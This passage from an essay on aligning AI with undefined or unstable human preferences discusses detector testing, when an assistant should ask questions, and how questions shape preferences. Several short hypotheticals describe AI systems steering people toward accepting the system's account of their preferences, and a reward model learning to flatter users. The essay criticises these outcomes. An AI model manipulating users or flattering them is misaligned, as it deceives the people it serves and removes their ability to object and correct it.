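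| 2, 6, 3, 5, 7, 2, 4 | No settled preference, or careless answers |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | Real indifference, or a habit of choosing the middle when there is no view |

Researchers could give a detector the first four surveys and see how well it predicts the other three. Participants' own forecasts are a demanding baseline, because a useful detector should reveal something about people's stability that they don't know themselves. For example, someone might always expect to answer 6 but give the ratings in the third row. From the third survey on, participants could explain why a rating differed from their forecast by two points or more, which may help identify real changes of mind.

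Li and colleagues estimate that 17.5 percent of 470 planned events changed people's preferences. They count an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six related ratings moved by three points or more. Some of this could be noise. If every rating had a 13 percent chance of moving that far by chance, independently of the others, about 18 percent of events would meet the definition without anyone's preferences changing. Participants also reported which plans they had delayed or cancelled. Comparing the ratings linked to those plans with the ratings linked to completed ones would better show how much the events mattered.

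The dataset has other limits for this purpose. The scale has a neutral midpoint but no "I can't say" option, and the released ratings leave out the attention checks. Almost all participants were under 40, and 87 percent worked in data annotation or AI training. This sample may suit a developer studying annotators, but people who rate things for a living may be more consistent than the public.

### Failures to look for

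An overall score can hide errors that affect particular groups, such as people with unusual but firm views. Someone may want both higher taxes and looser gun laws, and say so every time she is asked. A model that predicts answers from party positions will predict hers badly, and the detector may then label her as having no settled view. Training on simulated people would make this worse, because their opinions fit together too neatly. Test labels can have the same bias if researchers require a preference to fit with related attitudes, the last of the four signs Ghafouri and colleagues list.

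Researchers can find this error by taking people who gave the same answer to all four versions of a question and comparing false-alarm rates between those whose answer is rare for their profile and everyone else. Suppose a tenth of people with settled views hold a rare one, and the detector wrongly flags 40 percent of that tenth but fewer than 7 percent of the others. The overall false-alarm rate would be 10 percent, the same as in the earlier example, so it would not reveal the problem.

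A detector may also learn which topics people tend to have views on, and nothing about the person. Suppose half of the test questions are about obscure regulations, on which 80 percent of people lack a preference, and half are about food, on which 20 percent do. A detector that uses only the topic would give a randomly chosen person without a preference a higher score than a randomly chosen person with one 80 percent of the time, counting ties as half. That figure falls to 50 percent, no better than guessing, when the comparison is between people who answered the same question. Researchers should report the figure within each question as well as overall, and include questions on which people with and without a preference are both common.

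Finally, a detector may mistake low effort for the absence of a preference. Tired people give inconsistent answers even about things they care about. The token questions help identify low effort, because a participant who takes the $2 token when she could have had $3 was almost certainly not paying attention. Researchers could ask everyone to answer some token questions in a hurry and others with plenty of time. The detector's estimate of carelessness should rise when people hurry, while its estimated probability that they have no preference should stay close to zero.

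The same experiment is harder to interpret with pairs of AI responses, because people who become more consistent when given more time may have used that time to form a preference.

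## Acting on the result

A detector's estimate is useful only if it changes what a system does. Suppose an assistant is booking a train seat for a woman who hasn't said whether she wants the window or the aisle. If her preference is unknown, the assistant can ask her or look at her past bookings, and if it is undefined, either seat will do. The detector will often give an intermediate probability, such as a 40 percent chance that she has a preference, and the assistant then has to decide whether that justifies interrupting her.

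### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a question costs her 1 unit of time and annoyance. The wrong seat costs her 10 if she has a preference and nothing if she doesn't. Without asking, the assistant would guess, and would be right half the time. If p is the probability that she has a preference, the expected loss from guessing is

p × 0.5 × 10 = 5p.

Asking loses 1, and we assume for now that it always reveals a preference if there is one. Asking is therefore better than guessing only if 5p is more than 1, so p must be above 20 percent. At 40 percent, guessing would lose 2 on average, so the assistant should ask.

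Decision theorists call the expected benefit of an answer its value of information. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate how much each possible answer would improve their decisions, and ask a question only if the average improvement outweighed the burden of asking. This matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But their calculation assumes that the user already has a goal or preference. An assistant that assumed this about train seats would set p to 100 percent and always ask. If only 10 percent of passengers cared where they sat, questioning 1,000 of them would use 1,000 units and save 500.

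Small changes to the example can move the threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | Asking pays if the chance of a preference is above |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The wrong choice costs 100 | 2% |
| One answer in ten is mistaken | 25% |
| The assistant already guesses right 80% of the time | 50% |
| The person can easily correct a wrong choice, so it costs only 1.5 | Asking never pays |

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that considers users' ability to correct its answers when deciding whether to ask a question. When users could correct it easily, it often calculated that asking first would bring no benefit. In a separate test on household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked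 only about a fifth as many questions as that model. A language model simulated the users, each with a definite intent, so the tests don't show how the assistant would treat someone without one.

How much a question burdens someone also depends on what else they are doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. In that setting, an agent that finds the missing information itself leaves the person free to help with the other tasks.

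When the detector's result doesn't show whether a person has a preference, the assistant can first ask, "Do you mind which seat you get?" Answering this takes less thought than choosing a seat, so it might count as a loss of 0.2. If the assistant asks the full question only when the person says yes, the expected loss is 0.2 + p, where p is the probability that the person has a preference. That is better than guessing when p is above 5 percent, and better than going straight to the full question when p is below 80 percent. This approach relies on people being willing to say that they don't mind, which survey respondents often aren't.

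### When the question creates the preference

These calculations assume that a question changes only what the assistant knows. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that asking about preferences also helps to form them. They cite research showing that making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. A question may therefore have the most influence on people without settled preferences.

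Suppose that asking leaves half of the passengers who had no preference wanting a particular seat, and that one in ten of the seats people want turns out to be taken. For someone who already had a preference, asking now costs 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. For someone who didn't, it costs 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.5, because some of these people will be disappointed about a seat they would not otherwise have thought about. Guessing still costs 5 and 0. Asking pays only if

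2p + 1.5(1 − p) < 5p,

which raises the threshold from 20 to 33 percent.

The railway's records would also be misleading. If 100 of 1,000 passengers had a preference beforehand, and half of the other 900 formed one when asked, a later survey would find 550 people with settled preferences. The railway might conclude it was right to ask, since 55 percent is well above the threshold, even though only 10 percent had a preference before the assistant asked.

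An assistant can reduce this effect by listing the seats in random order and offering "no preference" as an answer. It can also store the date and wording of the question, so that nobody later mistakes the answer for a long-standing preference. If developers reward the assistant for every satisfied preference, training may favour questions that steer people toward whatever is easiest to supply.

The assumption that an undefined preference brings no loss is also more plausible for a choice of train seat than for a choice of career. Suppose the woman who could not rank a job in a laboratory against a job in a school would suffer a loss of 3 if an assistant accepted one of them for her, even though she had no preference. The expected loss from guessing would then be 5p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 2p, which is more than the loss from asking a question whatever p is. But if she has no ranking, asking her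 which job she prefers will not reveal one, so the assistant needs some other way to help.

### Information, time and open options

The assistant could give her information and time to form a view. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) say that a good assistant recognises that some choices are hard, helps the person make an informed one, and doesn't claim to know which option is best. This works well if she is undecided because she lacks facts or has the wrong ones. Kanwal and Tran mention their earlier finding that false beliefs can shape students' educational preferences, and that correcting the beliefs changes the preferences.

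The main objection is that the selection and order of the facts may decide the matter for her. The facts may also make no difference. After learning the odds, Nielsen and Rigotti's participants were just as likely to report that they couldn't rank two gambles.

Kanwal and Tran's constructive alignment treats a person's preferences as changing while they use an AI system, and limits how the system may change them. When estimates of those preferences are uncertain, conflicting or unstable, the system should protect the person's future options instead of acting on its best guess, for example by asking the laboratory for another week. This is most attractive when waiting does little harm and a mistake would be hard to undo. If a refundable train ticket costs 3 more, and being stuck with the wrong ticket costs 10, the refundable one is worth buying when there is more than a 30 percent chance that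 the passenger will want to change it.

But options don't stay open forever, and if she waits too long, the school will hire someone else. Kanwal and Tran give formulas for their other four constraints but describe this one only in words, so they don't say how much delay is too much.

One of the other constraints, a limit on influence, can miss influence on undecided people. It limits the difference between the person's expected preferences when using the system and their expected preferences under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. Suppose we put the woman's leaning on a scale from 0 for the school to 1 for the laboratory, and she would stay at 0.5 if left alone. An assistant could toss a coin and talk her firmly into whichever job came up. She would end at 0 or 1 with equal probability, so her expected leaning would still be 0.5 and the measured influence would be zero. Comparing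 the full distributions of outcomes, not just their averages, would solve this problem.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge the harder problem of who chooses the baseline and decides which changes count as improvements. If a person's preferences come from addiction or discrimination, leaving those preferences alone may be the wrong standard.

### Returning the choice to the person

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that machines should recognise hard choices, in which the options are on a par. In her view, the fact that options are on a par never justifies tossing a coin, although an outside reason such as lack of time might. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she thinks people can instead commit to an option, which makes it more valuable, or drift into it without committing. If the woman commits to teaching, the school becomes the better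 job for her. An assistant that correctly predicted her commitment could not substitute that prediction for the commitment itself, because the school is not better until she commits.

In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang compares leaving such choices to AI with letting well-meaning parents choose your career, city and spouse. Each choice might be perfectly good, but you would become the version of yourself your parents wanted. This is a good reason to doubt that letting AI choose is harmless just because a person's preference is undefined.

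Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project, led by Chang, that is building simplified versions of such systems. In recruitment, the software would refer a hard choice to the hiring committee. The committee would say which values matter most, and its answer would also affect how the software ranks later candidates. That could go wrong if the committee drifts, for example by picking the more productive of two candidates without much thought. If the software recorded this as a commitment to productivity, it would rank later candidates using a priority that nobody had endorsed.

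Returning the choice works best for important decisions that a person or committee has the time and authority to make. Chang told Cherwell that the change would be expensive. Wang objects that returning the choice is sometimes impossible, because a driverless car that passed every hard choice to a human driver would defeat its purpose and could be dangerous.

Wang considers two alternatives. The system could pick at random, which is fast and takes few resources but seems wrong for a choice like the one Sartre's student faced. Or developers could let it revise its own objectives until it has a preference. That might make the system accountable for its choice, which a random pick would not, but its goals could also drift from people's goals and become harder to explain. Wang adds that people may want to keep some of these decisions for themselves even if AI systems become able to make them.

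### Norms and explicit rules

A system can also rely on norms for its role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow such norms, and that everyone with a stake in a system should help agree on them. They think RLHF already works somewhat like this, because annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy it. Norms are most useful when the right action should not depend on the user's preference. For example, an assistant that handles medical records should keep them private even if the patient has never thought about privacy.

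Wang replies that norms for a role can conflict and produce hard choices of their own. Suppose a first-time novelist asks for comments on a weak manuscript. Norms of honesty and kindness both apply, and there may be no agreed way to weigh a blunt review against a gentle one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that a norm can still determine who should decide, for example by requiring the assistant to ask which the novelist wants. That doesn't help if the novelist has no preference either, or if the assistant has to act before it can ask. Wang also worries that replacing preferences with norms would give more power to experts and make alignment less democratic.

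Stuart Armstrong, who argues that human values are underdefined, has proposed filling the gaps with an explicit procedure. It starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons that people make in their heads while changing one thing and holding the rest constant, such as being rich instead of poor. Researchers would find these with short hypothetical questions designed to disturb people's views as little as possible. The procedure then has three main steps:

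- Group similar partial preferences and extend each group to situations the person has not considered.
- Put them on a common scale and add them up, giving more weight to those the person holds more strongly.
- Adjust the weights to reflect what kind of preferences the person wants to have.

Suppose the woman's partial preferences imply that the laboratory is better by 4 points on pay and the school is better by 5 points on holidays. With equal weights, the school wins by 1 point. If she also wishes she cared less about holidays, and the procedure therefore counts them at 60 percent, the school's advantage on holidays falls to 3 points and the laboratory wins by 1 point.

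An explicit rule is useful when a system has to act in many situations without stopping to ask, and people can inspect and criticise the rule. The main objection, which Armstrong acknowledges, is that no way of filling the gaps is neutral. The woman did not say that her wish should reduce the value of holidays to 60 percent, and at 90 percent the school would still rank higher. Armstrong accepts that the procedure could take many forms and hopes that any reasonable version would avoid disasters. That would be a considerable achievement for a powerful AI system, but it would not determine which job she should take. Nobody could tell from the complete ranking alone which parts of it came from her.

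### Two mistakes with different victims

A system that treats a real preference as undefined may override what someone wants. In the earlier example of false alarms, half of the 180 people whom the detector flagged did have a preference. Guessing for all 180 would give about 45 people the opposite of what they wanted, for a total loss of 450, compared with only 180 for asking everyone. Each flagged person still has a 50 percent chance of having a preference, and asking is better than guessing when that chance is above 20 percent. With these losses, a system should stop asking only if more than 80 percent of its alarms are correct.

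If developers treat an undefined preference as real, the person who answered may lose nothing, but the developers can end up training a model on an accidental pattern in the answers. Suppose people with no preference between two replies tend to choose the one on the left, and a software fault usually puts the more flattering reply there. The reward model will learn to score flattery highly, and the language model will learn to flatter its users. Some users will come to expect flattery, and their feedback will then seem to confirm the original result.

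Nobody in this example could complain that the system ignored their preference. Asking the original raters to explain their choices might not reveal the fault either, because people often defend choices they did not make. Chang argued in her interview with Cherwell that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts people's values, and that acting on the distortion at scale becomes misalignment.

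The ask-or-act calculation leaves this harm out because it assigns no loss to an undefined preference. Developers therefore need one cut-off for acting without asking and another for training on the answer. For example, a system might make a minor choice for someone without asking only if the chance that they have a preference is below 5 percent, while its developers might train on the person's answer only if that chance is above 90 percent. Between those figures, the system would still ask, but the developers would leave the answer out of the training data. They would also need to check that the excluded answers did not come mainly from people with unusual views.

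### Who can contest the label

A person's word about her own affairs should normally be enough to remove the label. If the passenger says she does want the window, the assistant loses almost nothing by believing her, even if she decided a second ago. When a system confidently predicts her choice, she should also be able to say that she hasn't made up her mind. To do either, she needs to know what the system has concluded about her and which of her answers it relied on.

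Armstrong expects that people might reject a machine's account of their true preferences even if it was a good one. He suggests that an AI system might then subtly steer them toward accepting it, provided that the account was safe. But people's objections are one of the few ways to find out that such an account is wrong, and steering people out of objecting would remove that check.

One person's objection can't settle a decision that affects many others, such as a rule for allocating kidneys. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people negotiate a system's norms. Those people could also decide how much evidence it takes to call a preference undefined and who should hear appeals.

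Developers should not make that decision alone, because they may benefit from the label. For example, a travel company might earn a higher commission on hotels in Lisbon than in Barcelona. If its assistant may choose the city whenever a customer has no preference, the company earns more by finding that many customers have none. It could produce evidence for that finding by asking confusing questions, which lead to inconsistent answers. A company that sells feedback data has the opposite incentive, because its data are worth more if every answer seems to express a real preference.

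One remedy is to remove the benefit, for example by having the assistant choose between the two cities at random or pass the extra commission on to the customer. Another is to publish how often the assistant finds no preference and what it then chooses. If it chose at random, it would have only about a 3 percent chance of picking Lisbon 60 or more times in 100, so a count well above 60 would need an explanation. An outside auditor should also see the questions and ask the same customers some of them again in clearer words.
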